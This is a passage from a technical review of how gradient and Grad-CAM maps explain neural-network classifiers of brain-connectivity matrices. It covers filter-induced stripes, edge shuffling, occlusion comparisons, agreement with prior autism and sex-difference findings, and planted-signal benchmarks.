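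Sharing weights this way requires far fewer of them. A matrix of 90 regions has 4,005 edges, while a cross-shaped filter has 180 weights. The disadvantage is that each weight applies to all of one region's edges. Kawahara and colleagues reply that the network can still emphasize a single edge by giving large weights to both regions it connects and by combining several filters.

They tested the design on simulated brain injuries of known severity. When the injury affected all the connections of one region, a small BrainNetCNN's predictions correlated at 0.81 with the true severity, against 0.65 for a fully connected network with about as many weights. For injuries spread over the whole brain, the correlations were 0.39 and 0.13. But both simulations suited the filters, because the damage followed rows and columns. Even in the second, each edge's damage was the average of one value from each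 of its two regions. Neither simulation damaged a few unrelated edges, which would have been the harder test. On real scans of infants born preterm, the advantage was smaller, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.24 for later motor skills.

Leming and colleagues tried the cross-shaped filters first, but some of their networks failed to train and accuracy did not improve. They settled on a simpler design with 24 filters that each cover a whole column, then 24 that each cover a whole row, and then three fully connected layers. They trained 300 of these networks for each classification task.

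### Why the map has stripes

Leming and Suckling later objected to the maps from this design because one important edge also raises the values of other edges in its row or column. The chain rule explains why. A column filter with weights w_i computes one number for each node j:

```
h(j) = Σ_i  w_i × A(i, j)
```

If the first layer has only this filter, the matrix can affect the class score only through these numbers. Write g_j for the derivative of the score with respect to h(j), the node gradient. The derivative with respect to a single entry is then

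```
∂score / ∂A(i, j) = w_i × g_j
```

Each entry of the input gradient is a row factor, w_i, times a column factor, g_j. A large w_i therefore brightens all of row i, except where the node gradient is zero, and a large g_j does the same for column j.

Take four nodes, a filter with the weights 0, 1, 0 and 2, and node gradients of 3, 0, 1 and 0. The input gradient is

```
0  0  0  0
3  0  1  0
0  0  0  0
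6  0  2  0
```

The map highlights the edges 2–1, 2–3, 4–1 and 4–3. Perhaps only edge 4–1 differs between patients and healthy people, and the network has kept some weight on node 2 because training rarely reduces an unneeded weight to exactly zero. The map is still correct about the network, because changing any of the four edges would change the network's score. But a reader who takes the map for a list of differences between the two groups would then wrongly conclude that the other three edges differ too.

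Better training cannot always remove such extra entries from the map. Suppose only the entries at row 4, column 1 and row 2, column 3 should have a gradient. A single column filter would need nonzero weights for nodes 4 and 2 and nonzero gradients for nodes 1 and 3, which would also produce values at row 4, column 3 and row 2, column 1. Two filters can avoid this if one has a weight only for node 4 and the other only for node 2.

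In general, K filters give a sum of K such products:

```
∂score / ∂A(i, j) = w_i(1) × g_j(1) + ... + w_i(K) × g_j(K)
```

A table of this form has a rank of at most K, where the rank is the smallest number of row-times-column patterns that add up to the table. The input gradient for a matrix of 116 regions could have rank 116, but in the networks of Leming and colleagues the limit is 24 for each frequency band. Averaging one network's gradients over thousands of people does not raise the limit, because the filter weights are the same for everyone. Averaging over differently trained networks can raise it, and so can taking absolute values or the maximum over several frequency bands, as Leming and colleagues did. Their published maps can therefore have a rank above 24, but they still consist of striped parts. If many of the networks give one region a large weight, its stripe remains in the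 average.

The cross-shaped filters of BrainNetCNN produce stripes in the same way. An entry A(p, q) affects every output in row p, with the weight r_q, and every output in column q, with the weight c_p. Its derivative is therefore the sum of two products, and K filters allow a rank of up to 2K. The 32 filters that Kawahara and colleagues used in one version allow a rank of up to 64 out of a possible 90, which is a loose limit. The filters still make it easier to learn a pattern across all the edges of a region than one across a few scattered edges. A region whose edges all stand out in the map looks like a hub, and Kawahara and colleagues describe several regions this way. The brain may have such hubs, but the architecture also tends to produce them in the map.

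The example also shows that the map of a symmetric matrix need not be symmetric. The entries in row 4, column 1 and row 1, column 4 represent the same edge, but the first has a gradient of 6 and the second has a gradient of 0. The score's response to an edge is the sum of its two gradients, which can cancel. For example, with weights of 1, 1, −1 and 1 and node gradients of 1, −1, 1 and 1, every entry of the input gradient is 1 or −1, but the score responds only to the edges 4–1 and 2–3. A map of the absolute values of the individual entries would highlight every edge equally.

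### One name, several computations

The derivation applies to the input gradient. Many papers on brain connectivity call their maps class activation maps or Grad-CAM maps, and these names do not always refer to the same calculation. The four-region table shows how much this can matter. Set its diagonal to zero, number the regions in their original order (left visual, right visual, left motor, right motor), and use the filter and node gradients from the last example. The filter gives the nodes values of 1.0, 0.4, 1.5 and 0.2, and the score is 3 × 1.0 + 1 × 1.5 = 4.5. Four plausible calculations lead to these results:

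| Calculation | What receives a value | Where the map peaks |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Each entry | Right motor to left visual (6) |
| Input gradient times input | Each entry | Right visual to left visual (2.4) |
| Grad-CAM formula applied to the input | Each entry | Between the two visual regions (0.6) |
| Grad-CAM at the column-filter layer | Each node | Left motor (1.5) |

The third calculation treats the matrix as a single feature map. It multiplies every entry by the same average gradient, here 0.75, so the map is a paler copy of the matrix. The last calculation is ordinary Grad-CAM, with the filter's output as the feature map. That output has one value per node, so the map does too. If software stretches the map over the matrix, every column becomes a uniform stripe. Because Grad-CAM averages the gradients over the nodes, the map also gives some heat to the right visual and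 right motor nodes, whose gradients are zero.

Leming and colleagues cite the Grad-CAM paper, but they describe their maps as the derivative of the network's output with respect to the input matrix, with the same dimensions as that matrix. By this description, the maps are input gradients, so the rank limit applies to each of them before any further processing. Kawahara and colleagues also used input gradients, described them as such, and credited Simonyan and colleagues.

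Li and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the second edge-to-edge layer of a modified BrainNetCNN and reduced the result to one score per region. Each cell in that layer's 116 by 116 feature maps depends on every edge in the matrix, because each output of the first layer combines a whole row and column of the matrix, and each output of the second combines a row and column of those outputs. A high value in row i and column j therefore does not show that the edge between regions i and j was important, even though the map is laid out like a map of edges. Reporting regions instead of edges is more cautious, but it does not shrink the receptive fields.

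### Random reordering and averaging

Leming and Suckling gave two more reasons for abandoning column filters. A map from a single network can be spurious, and a filter that combines all the edges of a region dilutes the effect of a single important edge. Their remedy was to break up the rows altogether:

1. They took the 6,670 different edge values of each matrix, which fill a table of 115 by 58 cells exactly once.
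2. They shuffled these values into a random order, which was the same for all three frequency bands.
3. They trained a network with 256 filters of 1 by 58 cells, each covering one row of the shuffled table, followed by three fully connected layers.
4. They repeated this for 300 networks, each with its own random order and its own random selection of scans, balanced for sex, age, head size and head movement.
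5. They computed maps for all 300 networks, arranged by the original regions, and averaged them. The result was one map of 116 by 116 entries for each scan.

Shuffling the edges was important because reordering only the regions would have left all the edges of each region in one row, and the stripes would have remained.

In the shuffled table, an important edge still raises the values of others in its row and column, but these are now random edges from all over the brain and differ between networks. Two given edges share a row in about 0.9 percent of random orders and a column in about 1.7 percent, which together come to about eight of 300 networks, so the effect nearly disappears in the average. With ordinary column filters, two edges of the same region can share a row or column in all 300. The remedy would work even if the maps came from Grad-CAM at the filter layer, which gives all 58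 edges in a row the same value, because each edge's average would combine its values from 300 different groups.

Reordering also helps to interpret stripes. If a region's overall signal differs between the classes, all of its edges may differ, and a faithful map should show a stripe. A stripe that remains after random reordering cannot come from the shape of the filters.

In the published version of the study, *Deep learning for sex classification in resting-state and task functional brain networks* (2021), Leming and Suckling concede that shuffling seems to defeat the purpose of convolution. They kept the filters because they wanted to compare the study with their earlier work, and because shared weights reduce the risk of overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training data. The shuffling does not seem to have reduced accuracy much. The 300 networks together reached an AUROC of 0.846,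 compared with 0.830 for the earlier column filters on scans from the same source, though the two studies selected their scans differently.

The averaged map, however, describes no single network. Suppose two edges carry the same information, and half of the networks rely on one and half on the other. The average shows both at half strength, although no network uses both. The map comes closer to describing the whole ensemble, which classifies a scan by averaging the networks' outputs. If the maps are plain gradients of those outputs, their average is the gradient of the ensemble's output. This no longer holds if a ReLU or rescaling changes each map before the averaging. A user who wants to know why one network misclassified a scan needs that network's own map, including any distortion from its random row order.

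### Graph neural networks

A graph neural network avoids the problem of row order by defining neighbours differently. Two regions are neighbours if an edge connects them, wherever the atlas lists them. Kim and Ye (2020), in *Understanding Graph Isomorphism Network for rs-fMRI Functional Connectivity Analysis*, divided the brain into 400 regions, kept the strongest 30 percent of the correlations as edges and ignored differences in strength among them. Each region starts with a list of numbers, its features. Every layer then updates the features of each region v:

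```
new(v) = MLP( (1 + ε) × old(v) + Σ old(u) over all neighbours u of v )
```

Here MLP is a small fully connected network, the same for every region, and ε is a learned number. To classify the brain, the network adds up the features of all regions, so the score does not depend on their order. Kim and Ye show that the graph network is closely related to ordinary convolution. It combines each region with the regions connected to it, much as a filter of width two combines each value with the one next to it.

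Reordering the nodes leaves a graph network's score unchanged only if their features and edges are reordered in the same way. *Multi-Site Transfer Classification of Major Depressive Disorder* (2026), a study of 3,335 people, reports that its graph network no longer produced the same layered feature maps after the researchers shuffled the node order. A consistent reordering should have made no difference, so the shuffle presumably separated the nodes from their edges or features.

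Independence from order also means that, without further information, the network cannot distinguish two regions that have the same pattern of connections, even if one processes vision and the other movement. Kim and Ye solved this by giving each region a unique label as its features, a list of 400 numbers with a 1 in that region's position and 0 everywhere else. Accuracy was much lower when they used the region's coordinates or average activity instead. *Intelligent diagnosis of major depressive disorder with edge convolution and contrastive learning* (2026) treats independence from order as a reason to avoid graph networks and returns to whole-row and whole-column filters, in which every weight belongs to a particular region.

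The maps show regions and not edges. Kim and Ye applied the Grad-CAM formula to the labels at the input. Label j is itself a feature map, with a 1 at region j and zeros elsewhere, so its weight becomes the value of region j on the map:

```
map(j) = Σ_i  ∂score / ∂X(i, j)
```

X(i, j) is the value of label j at region i. Only region j has this label, but Grad-CAM sums the gradients over all 400 regions, so it includes places where the feature is absent, as it does in an image. Multiplying each gradient by its own input value, as HiResCAM does, would leave only the term for region j. With either method, the map has 400 values for a graph with about 24,000 edges, and it cannot show which of a region's connections mattered.

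Kim and Ye compared their maps with class activation maps from another kind of graph network. They took the 20 highest-ranking regions in a map based on all the scans in the study and checked how many were also in the top 20 when the map was based on a tenth of the scans. For the class "female", the overlap was 63.5 percent with their method and 46.5 percent with the other. With half of the scans, it was 92.5 and 70.0 percent. Since both the networks and the mapping methods differed, the comparison does not show which difference made the results more stable. Stability also does not prove that a map is faithful, because a map that highlighted the same 20 regions whatever the scans contained would score 100 percent.

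## What maps of brain-connectivity classifiers have shown

Researchers who map a connectivity classifier usually want to learn about the brain rather than to debug the network. If the map for "autism" highlights the edges of one region, they want to conclude that this region works differently in autistic people. That conclusion follows only if the network used those edges, and used them because they differ between the groups.

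### Nine collections of scans and 900 networks

In 2020, Leming and colleagues assembled 43,838 functional connectivity matrices from 17,614 people, then the largest such set drawn from multiple sources. They started with 70,284 candidate scans from nine research collections, but many dropped out during processing, and there were too many to inspect one by one. They trained 300 column-filter networks for each of three classifications: autistic versus non-autistic people, women versus men, and scans recorded during a task versus scans recorded at rest.

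The researchers trained each network on its own random selection of scans, about 4,000 for autism and 10,000 for the other tasks. In every selection, the two classes were similar in age and came from the same collections in equal proportions. To classify a scan, they averaged the outputs of all networks whose test set included it.

| | Autism | Sex | Task or rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, networks combined | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
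| AUROC, average single network | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Accuracy, networks combined (%) | 67.0 | 69.7 | 85.2 |
| Accuracy, average single network (%) | 57.1 | 63.3 | 84.3 |

They then averaged the maps for each task, took the highest value across the four frequency bands and plotted the 100 strongest of the 6,670 edges. For autism, these edges converged on the right caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain, and on the paracentral lobule, at the top of the brain near the midline. The cerebellum, temporal lobe and limbic system also stood out, though less strongly. The map for sex was more diffuse, emphasizing the frontal lobe, with few edges below the cortex. The map for task versus rest highlighted the default mode network, mostly in the left hemisphere, as well as visual areas and the supplementary motor area.

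Leming and colleagues included comparisons of sex and of task against rest partly as a check, because earlier research on these is more secure than on autism. The map for task against rest agrees best with that research. It highlights the default mode network, which is known to quieten when people turn to a task, and visual areas, which is expected because many of the tasks involved looking at pictures. Individual convolutional networks also classified 84 percent of these scans correctly. But autism was much harder to classify, and a method that works on an easy classification may still fail on a hard one.

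### What the autism map can support

The paper states that its maps do not show whether a highlighted connection is stronger or weaker in autistic people, or whether it matters by itself or only as part of a larger pattern. Averaging the maps makes the direction of a difference even harder to read. The researchers computed each map for the class that the network had predicted, so the average mixes evidence for autism with evidence against it.

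The networks' accuracy also limits what the maps can show. A single autism network classified 57.1 percent of scans correctly, so about 43 of every 100 maps that went into the average explained a wrong answer. If a network recognized some scans with certainty and guessed the rest, getting half of those right, this accuracy would mean that it recognized about 14 scans in 100. The same calculation gives about 69 for task against rest. Real networks do not divide scans so neatly, but the comparison shows how little a single autism network had learned that held for new people.

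A map can faithfully show which edges a poor classifier uses, but it is then weaker evidence about autism. Averaging over 300 networks helps because the quirks of single networks tend to cancel out, and the combined accuracy of 67 percent shows that the networks shared some real information. However, averaging also preserves any error the networks have in common. One possible shared error is the striping from the column filters, which favours maps that converge on one or two regions.

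Leming and colleagues matched the autism and comparison groups for age and collection, but not for sex or head movement. More men than women have an autism diagnosis, so a network could have gained some accuracy by recognizing men.

A second analysis in the same paper gives a further reason for caution. It examined the layer with 24 filters and 116 values per filter. For each value, the researchers found the ten scans that raised it most and noted which collection most of them came from. They then calculated a diversity index for each filter:

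```
D = [ arctan( ln( (1 − √(Σ F_k²)) / √(Σ (F_k − T_k)² / 2) ) ) + π/2 ] / π
```

F_k is the share of collection k within the filter, and T_k is its share across all filters. The index is 0 if a filter responds most strongly to a single collection, and 1 if its shares match the overall shares. If two collections have equal overall shares, a filter with shares of 60 and 40 percent scores 0.75, and one with 90 and 10 percent scores 0.19.

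In the networks that classified sex, most filters mixed the collections. In the autism networks, a disproportionate number of filters had an index near zero, and Leming and colleagues conclude that these networks probably treated parts of the data separately. The collections differ in their scanners and their participants, with one consisting mainly of children and another mainly of adolescents.

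Because the researchers had balanced the collections, a scan's origin could not predict its diagnosis. A network could still use the origin to select which rule to apply. An edge that differs between scanners but not between diagnoses might then appear on the autism map, much as a suppressor variable can. The paper does not connect its two analyses, so it is unclear whether the edges of the caudate nucleus fed filters that mixed the collections or filters that responded to only one.

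### Agreement with earlier findings

Leming and colleagues describe their results as "largely validated by prior findings". For autism, they cite studies that found unusual connectivity or volume in the caudate nucleus. They cite no such support for the paracentral lobule, although their conclusion calls both regions consistent with many previous studies. The caudate studies also disagree about the nature of the difference. The map does not show whether connections are stronger or weaker, so it is consistent with reports of either.

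Such comparisons are common because researchers have little else to compare with. Munroe, da Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, reviewed 75 studies. They list "biological validity" among five properties that researchers had evaluated, and note that the correct explanation is usually unavailable. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2023), in *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, write that the field has no agreed way to validate explanations of a trained network, and that different methods often disagree.

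A match between one of a map's two top regions and the autism literature is weak evidence, because it could easily arise by chance. Earlier studies have linked autism to the cerebellum, the basal ganglia, the amygdala and parts of the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes. In the atlas of 116 regions, the cerebellum has 26 regions, and the caudate nucleus, putamen and pallidum, which belong to the basal ganglia, add six more. Two regions chosen at random would include at least one of these 32 in 48 percent of cases, and counting the cortical areas would raise the figure further.

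In a later study of autism, *Single-participant structural similarity matrices lead to greater accuracy in classification of participants*, Leming, Baron-Cohen and Suckling (2021) used 29,288 pairs of functional and structural scans, many from the same collections. They replaced the column filters with the random reordering of edges, and matched the groups for sex, head movement and head size as well as age and collection. The networks trained on functional connectivity did about as well as before, with a combined AUROC of 0.70, but the functional map no longer centred on the caudate nucleus. It highlighted scattered connections, with faint clusters around the left inferior parietal lobe, the left middle temporal lobe, the left olfactory region and the upper vermis, part of the cerebellum.

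The paper again cited earlier research in support, this time meta-analyses that had reported network-wide differences in autism but no consistent local ones. Published findings were therefore compatible with a map that had a strong peak and, a year later, with a map that had none. The map may have changed because of the filters, the matching, the selection of scans or something else. Whatever the cause, readers could not have predicted from the first map's agreement with published findings that its peak would disappear.

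Chance agreement is easier to calculate when a study names its target regions and reports how many of them it found. *Biomarker Investigation Using Multiple Brain Measures from MRI Through Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2025, did so for Alzheimer's disease. It applied Grad-CAM to a graph network that classified structural connectivity matrices of 132 regions with a median accuracy of 74 percent. The researchers averaged the Grad-CAM values over each region's edges and tested whether this average differed between patients and healthy people, which it did for 46 regions. Of these, 16 belonged to the target, the default mode network, which the researchers defined as 31 regions.

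A random choice of 46 regions would include about 11 from the target, and 16 or more in about 2 percent of cases. This is some evidence of a real overlap, but it is weaker than the 2 percent figure suggests, because neighbouring regions and matching regions in the two hemispheres tend to vary together, which makes large overlaps more likely by chance. The study also gives a more favourable count, in which a region is a hit if it reached significance in at least one hemisphere. The map then found 12 of 17 target regions (71 percent), compared with about nine for a random choice.

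According to the study, researchers have no single definition of the default mode network, and some include the hippocampus and the amygdala. Each region added to this target raises the number of hits expected by chance.

Judging methods by whether they find expected regions can also distort the comparison between them. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a March 2026 survey, describes a study of three-dimensional brain scans in which class activation maps found some regions that experts also considered relevant, while occlusion failed to identify discriminative regions. Occlusion can miss regions whose information is duplicated elsewhere, but it tests the network, which a comparison with experts' judgement does not do.

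### Where the map and occlusion disagreed

Leming and Suckling directly compared a map with occlusion, using 16,970 scans from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Their classifiers identified sex with a combined AUROC of 0.89 for scans taken at rest and 0.77 for scans taken during a task in which people looked at faces and shapes. The researchers examined three brain networks selected in advance: the default mode network; the central executive network, which dominates during demanding mental work; and the salience network, which responds to events such as pain or emotional stimuli.

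The map's values for each brain network's edges were compared with those for all other edges using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The salience network stood out most, with a d above 0.57 for both kinds of scan. In the default mode network, only the edges between its own regions stood out. The central executive network's edges did not differ noticeably from the rest.

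For occlusion, they trained new classifiers on half of the edges. In one set of 300 classifiers, this half always included the edges of a given brain network, and in another set it never did. Both sets used the same number of edges, so any difference in accuracy had to come from which edges they used. The researchers did this for the 45 edges within each brain network, and again for all 1,105 edges with at least one end in it, which make up about a sixth of the matrix. They trained 3,600 classifiers in total.

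With the 45 inner edges, only one result was statistically significant. Without the inner edges of the salience network, the average AUROC for scans at rest fell from 0.835 to 0.831. The larger groups of edges had clearer effects:

| Brain network | Does it stand out on the map? | Fall in AUROC at rest | Fall in AUROC during a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central executive | No | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| Default mode | Inner edges only | 0.009 | 0.009 |
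| Salience | Yes, most of the three | 0.010 | 0.003 |

All the drops except the last were significant. Leaving out the brain network that the map did not single out had the largest effect.

These effects are small. Every fall in the table is less than the standard deviation of AUROC among single classifiers, which was about 0.02 at rest and 0.03 during a task. The falls reached significance because the researchers compared 300 classifiers with 300 others. All of these drew on the same pool of scans, so the test shows only that the difference would probably recur if someone trained more classifiers on this pool, not that it would recur in other people.

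The paper is inconsistent about which networks mattered for the scans during a task. In the 2020 preprint, the results text names both the central executive and the default mode network as significant, while a figure caption names only the central executive network. The 2021 published version corrects the caption, but its discussion still calls the central executive network the only one that mattered for these scans. The table supports the results section, because leaving out either network lowers the score by a similar amount. Which network's removal lowers it more depends on the measure. When the 300 classifiers vote together, the score falls by 0.017 without the default mode network and by 0.008 without the central executive network.

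Leming and Suckling suggest that the map and occlusion disagree because a network may use an edge to sort the data without using it to separate the classes. Their analogy is a classifier for cats and dogs whose images include panthers and Labradors. Black fur does not distinguish cats from dogs, but it may help the classifier to identify black panthers and black Labradors as subgroups and then process each differently. Similarly, an edge might help to tell scans at rest from scans during a task. This fits their finding that the maps for the two kinds of scan hardly differed, although the classifiers were much better at one than at the other.

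The analogy explains why a map might highlight an edge that turns out to be unimportant under occlusion. The central executive network is the opposite case, because removing it mattered but the map did not highlight it. The analogy could explain this only indirectly, if sorting made many other edges hot and so kept the network from standing out. The preprint also mentions a few very hot edges in this network, whose effect would disappear in an average over all its edges. It calls this a very minor effect, and the published version leaves it out.

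A simpler explanation is that many edges carry the same information. If the classifier spreads its weight over ten such edges, each looks unremarkable on the map, but removing all ten deletes the signal. Leaving out every edge of ten brain regions removes everything the classifier could learn about those regions, which might lower the accuracy whichever ten a researcher picked. Leming and Suckling did not repeat the test with ten random regions, so the falls of about 0.01 for all three brain networks at rest may not be specific to those networks. The occlusion result is therefore not a reliable standard for judging the map.

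The two methods agreed better on the salience network, at least for scans at rest. But much of the network's heat on the map may come from a single edge, the one between the left and right amygdala, which had by far the highest value. According to the preprint, this edge may drive the result, and independent verification is needed. The preprint also summarizes earlier studies of the amygdala's response to emotional scenes, some of which found more activity in men, some more in women, and some no difference.

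The earlier map for sex, from the nine collections, showed few edges below the cortex, so the two maps differ on the edge that dominates the later map. The studies used different filters and scans, and only the later study matched men and women for head size and head movement.

### Comparing the map with ordinary group differences

Researchers can also compare a map with the effect size for each edge, a conventional statistic that measures how far apart the two groups' averages are in the same data. The 2021 autism study did this for functional connectivity and for a new type of structural matrix. Most edges differed significantly between the groups, but the maps did not correlate significantly with the effect sizes. Leming and colleagues conclude that the classifier relied very little, if at all, on differences that conventional statistics can detect.

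The lack of correlation between the maps and the group differences has at least two possible explanations. The networks may have combined many edges in ways that no comparison of single edges would reveal, and finding such patterns is a reason to use a network. Or they may have relied on ordinary group differences that the maps failed to show. Even in a linear model, an edge's gradient need not match the difference between the groups. A suppressor variable, for example, can have a large gradient without differing between them. The combined AUROC of 0.73 for structural matrices shows that the networks learned something, but we can't tell what from the missing correlation.

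Classifier weights and separate statistical tests can agree closely in other settings. *Reproducible sex differences in personalised functional network topography in youth*, published in June 2025, trained support vector machines, a simpler kind of classifier, to tell boys from girls by how each person's functional networks are laid out on the cortex. The average AUROC was 0.96. The classifiers' weights correlated at 0.85 with the results of separate statistical tests at each location, which was highly significant against a chance model that accounts for the spatial pattern of brain maps. Readers can therefore be fairly confident that the weights reflect real differences between the groups, though the weights add little to what the simpler tests had already found.

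The structural matrices in the autism study also show how the way a matrix is built can shape its map. Each entry measures how much the distribution of grey matter differs between two regions, rather than a connection between them. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, as if both were piles of earth. In the simplest case, each region has a single value and the distance is the difference between the two values. If three regions have the values 2, 5 and 9, the first region is 3 from the second and 7 from the third, and the second and third are 4 apart. If the first region's value rises to 3, its distances fall to 2 and 6, while the distance between the other two stays at 4.

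In a matrix of 116 regions, a change in one region alters all 115 of its edges. Any local change would therefore appear as a hub, even though random reordering had removed the influence of the filters. The map for structural matrices had clear hubs at the left and right Heschl's gyrus, which processes sound, and at the upper vermis. Leming and colleagues recognize this effect and interpret the hubs as signs of subtle changes within these regions. They warn against reading them as centres of a brain network that characterizes autism.

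The hubs also depended on how the researchers processed the map. They first replaced each edge's heat with its betweenness, which measures how many of the shortest routes through the map include that edge. This puts extreme emphasis on a few edges, and the researchers reported that they could isolate the hubs meaningfully only after this step.

A third set of networks received only the average grey matter volume of each region, calculated from the same images. Its AUROC was 0.70, not far below that of the structural matrices, but its map had very little in common with theirs. The right supplementary motor area, the right middle frontal lobe and the left insula ranked near the top. The networks could also classify matrices that recorded how much each person changed the pattern of their group, but the maps for these were inconsistent. The regions that appear to differ in autism therefore depend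 on the input, and the networks' accuracy does not show which map to believe.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies use different networks, but many still select their findings by rank. *DuSCN-FusionNet* (2026) applied Grad-CAM to a network that classifies attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from matrices of structural covariance, which describe how the anatomy of different regions is related. The researchers combined the heat across rows and columns into one score per region, averaged the scores over all people and kept the regions above the 90th percentile as candidate biomarkers. This rule keeps about a tenth of the regions even if the map contains only noise. The researchers also tested each region for anatomical differences between the groups. These tests can support the claim that a region differs in ADHD, but they can't show that the network used the region because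 they don't involve the network.

*Multi‐Site Transfer Classification of Major Depressive Disorder*, a study of 3,335 people, displays the top 1 percent of edges. The strongest lay within the default mode network and within the frontoparietal network, which overlaps with the central executive network. The reported accuracy was 70.1 percent when the length of training was chosen for each site to give the best validation result, and 66.8 percent when it was fixed in advance. To support the map, the study cites earlier research on these networks and reports that its key results were stable when the researchers analysed several large sites separately. The separate analyses are more useful than the citations because they make it less likely that one hospital's scanner produced the pattern. They do not rule out a difference between patients and healthy people that appears at every site for reasons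 other than depression, such as medication or head movement.

*A Framework for Comparison and Interpretation of Machine Learning Classifiers* (March 2025) compared maps across four types of neural network that classify autism from functional connectivity and brain structure. It used SmoothGrad, which averages input gradients over noisy copies of the input. The highlighted regions overlapped considerably, although their order varied. All four networks emphasized functional features of the temporal cortex, and their top 100 connections included more from the left hemisphere than from the right. This suggests that the maps do not depend on the quirks of one architecture. But the four networks were trained on the same data, so a flaw in the data could cause the same error in all of them.

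The studies also differ in how much they claim for a highlighted connection. *Learning brain dynamics across distinct scaling regimes reveals psychiatric signatures*, from May 2026, multiplies estimates of connectivity inside its network by the gradient of the training error, and describes the result as revealing "clinically relevant biomarkers". *Universum Inspired Graph Contrast Learning for Major Depressive Disorder Identification*, from September 2026, adapts Grad-CAM to a graph network and is more careful. It describes a region's score as a conditional sensitivity, meaning how much the class score changes if the network's internal values for that region change slightly while all others stay fixed. Researchers can test this claim about the network without knowing which regions depression affects.

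## Testing maps when nobody can read the input

Weight randomization and deletion curves work on a connectivity matrix as they do on a photograph, with the same weaknesses. But nobody can look at a matrix and notice that the map highlights an odd place. Researchers can partly compensate by planting a known signal in the data, scanning the same people again, and comparing the map with maps from networks trained on data with no signal.

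### Planted signals

In a planted-signal test, researchers build a dataset so that they know which entries carry information about the class. They train a network on it and measure how much of the map's heat falls on those entries.

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, planted shapes made of four square blocks, like the pieces in Tetris, in noisy images of 64 by 64 pixels. They set four problems:

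- A T-shape near the top left marks one class, and an L-shape near the bottom right marks the other.
- The shapes stay in these places, but they scale the background noise instead of adding to it.
- The T or L appears at a random position and angle.
- Every image contains both shapes, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether the two match.

Each problem had three backgrounds: independent noise in every pixel, smoothed noise in which nearby pixels vary together, and greyscale ImageNet photographs. For each combination of problem and background, Clark and colleagues generated 40,000 images and trained a fully connected network and a small convolutional network, plus a linear model for the first problem. They made the signal strong enough for an average accuracy of at least 80 percent, then applied 16 explanation methods, including Guided Grad-CAM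 but not plain Grad-CAM or CAM. As baselines, they used four maps that don't depend on the network: the outputs of two edge detectors, random numbers and the image itself.

No method was best in every test. Backgrounds of smoothed noise usually lowered the scores, and against them a simple edge detector beat nearly every method on both the moving-shape and matching-shape problems. Networks that classified about equally well could have very different maps.

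Such a benchmark tests whether a map marks places with information about the class, which is not the same as location faithfulness. The two can differ when the noise is smoothed. A pixel just outside the shape then shares its noise with the pixels inside, so a network can use it as a suppressor variable and subtract it. A faithful map would have heat on that pixel, and the benchmark would count the heat as an error. With independent noise, the outside pixels contain nothing useful to the network, so heat there is more likely to be a real error. A network may also need only part of a shape, so Clark and colleagues included a score that gives the share of all heat inside the shape and does not penalize a map for leaving some of the shape dark.

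In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) used an input closer to a connectivity matrix. They generated tables of 50 variables at 50 time steps, and typically added 1 to certain cells for one class and subtracted 1 from the same cells for the other. They paired each layout of these cells with seven kinds of background, which made 70 datasets. Depending on the layout, the informative cells filled anywhere from less than 5 percent to more than 35 percent of the table.

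The results cover only networks that classified more than 95 percent of the examples correctly. Most of their maps highlighted the right time steps but not the right variables. If a map highlighted one variable at a time step, it highlighted nearly all the others too, and many maps were little better than a random ranking. Maps from a convolutional network given the whole table as an image did separate the informative cells from the rest. Ismail and colleagues do not recommend treating time series as images as a general solution, because it often lowers accuracy.

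They call the cause of the failure an open question. The filters may be part of the cause in one of their architectures, the temporal convolutional network. These filters slide along the time axis and cover all variables at once. The column filters of Leming and colleagues, which produce stripes, similarly cover all edges of a region. But recurrent networks and transformers also had poor maps, so filter shape cannot be the whole explanation.

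Ismail and colleagues propose a two-step repair. They blank out one time step at a time and measure how much the whole map changes. For the time steps that matter, they then blank out one variable at a time and measure the change. They multiply the two changes to get the new importance value. With plain gradients on a temporal convolutional network, this raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 when the informative block had a fixed position, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when it moved.

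Planted data also allow a cleaner deletion test. Because the researchers knew how they had generated the background, they could avoid unnatural inputs by replacing removed cells with fresh draws from the same process. Even so, the methods whose deletions reduced accuracy most steeply mostly had the lowest precision and recall. Removing a few cells can be enough to change a network's prediction, so a map that ranks those cells first may still miss most of the signal.

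### What a correct map should contain

McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding using Deep Neural Networks*, used planted signals to work out what a correct map looks like when classes overlap. Their simulated "brains" were images of 32 by 32 pixels in three classes, A, B and C. Each class had six active patches: one of its own, one shared with each of the other two classes, and three common to all. A patch that is active in every class says nothing about the class, however bright it is. The researchers therefore defined the correct map for class A as the activity in A minus the average over the three classes:

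| Patch is active in | Activity in A | Average of the classes | Correct map for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| A and B | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| B and C | 0 | 2/3 | −2/3 |

In the last two rows, the lack of activity is evidence for A. A map that multiplies the gradient by the input loses this evidence because the input there is close to zero. Class activation maps have a similar limit because they multiply by the activations of the feature maps, so a cell without activation stays dark. They can show the lack of activity only if some filter responds to it.

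McClure and colleagues compared several kinds of gradient map and found that adversarial training gave the best match. This method adds a small change to each training example, chosen to harm the prediction most, so the network learns not to react sharply to tiny changes. This makes its gradients less erratic.

They repeated the comparison on real fMRI data, using three-dimensional images of brain activity from 965 people during seven kinds of task. The reference map was now the person's activity in a task minus their average over all tasks. A linear model recognized 97.4 percent of the tasks, an ordinary convolutional network 98.4 percent and an adversarially trained one 98.1 percent, and the differences were not significant. The maps differed much more, and those of the adversarially trained network agreed best with the reference. Gradient times input agreed worst, and was the only method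 for the convolutional networks that did worse than the linear model's gradients.

The reference on real data describes the person's brain activity, not the network. Two networks can reach 98 percent accuracy by using different parts of that activity, and a faithful map of either could miss much of the reference. Adversarial training produces a new network, so it cannot improve the map of one already in use.

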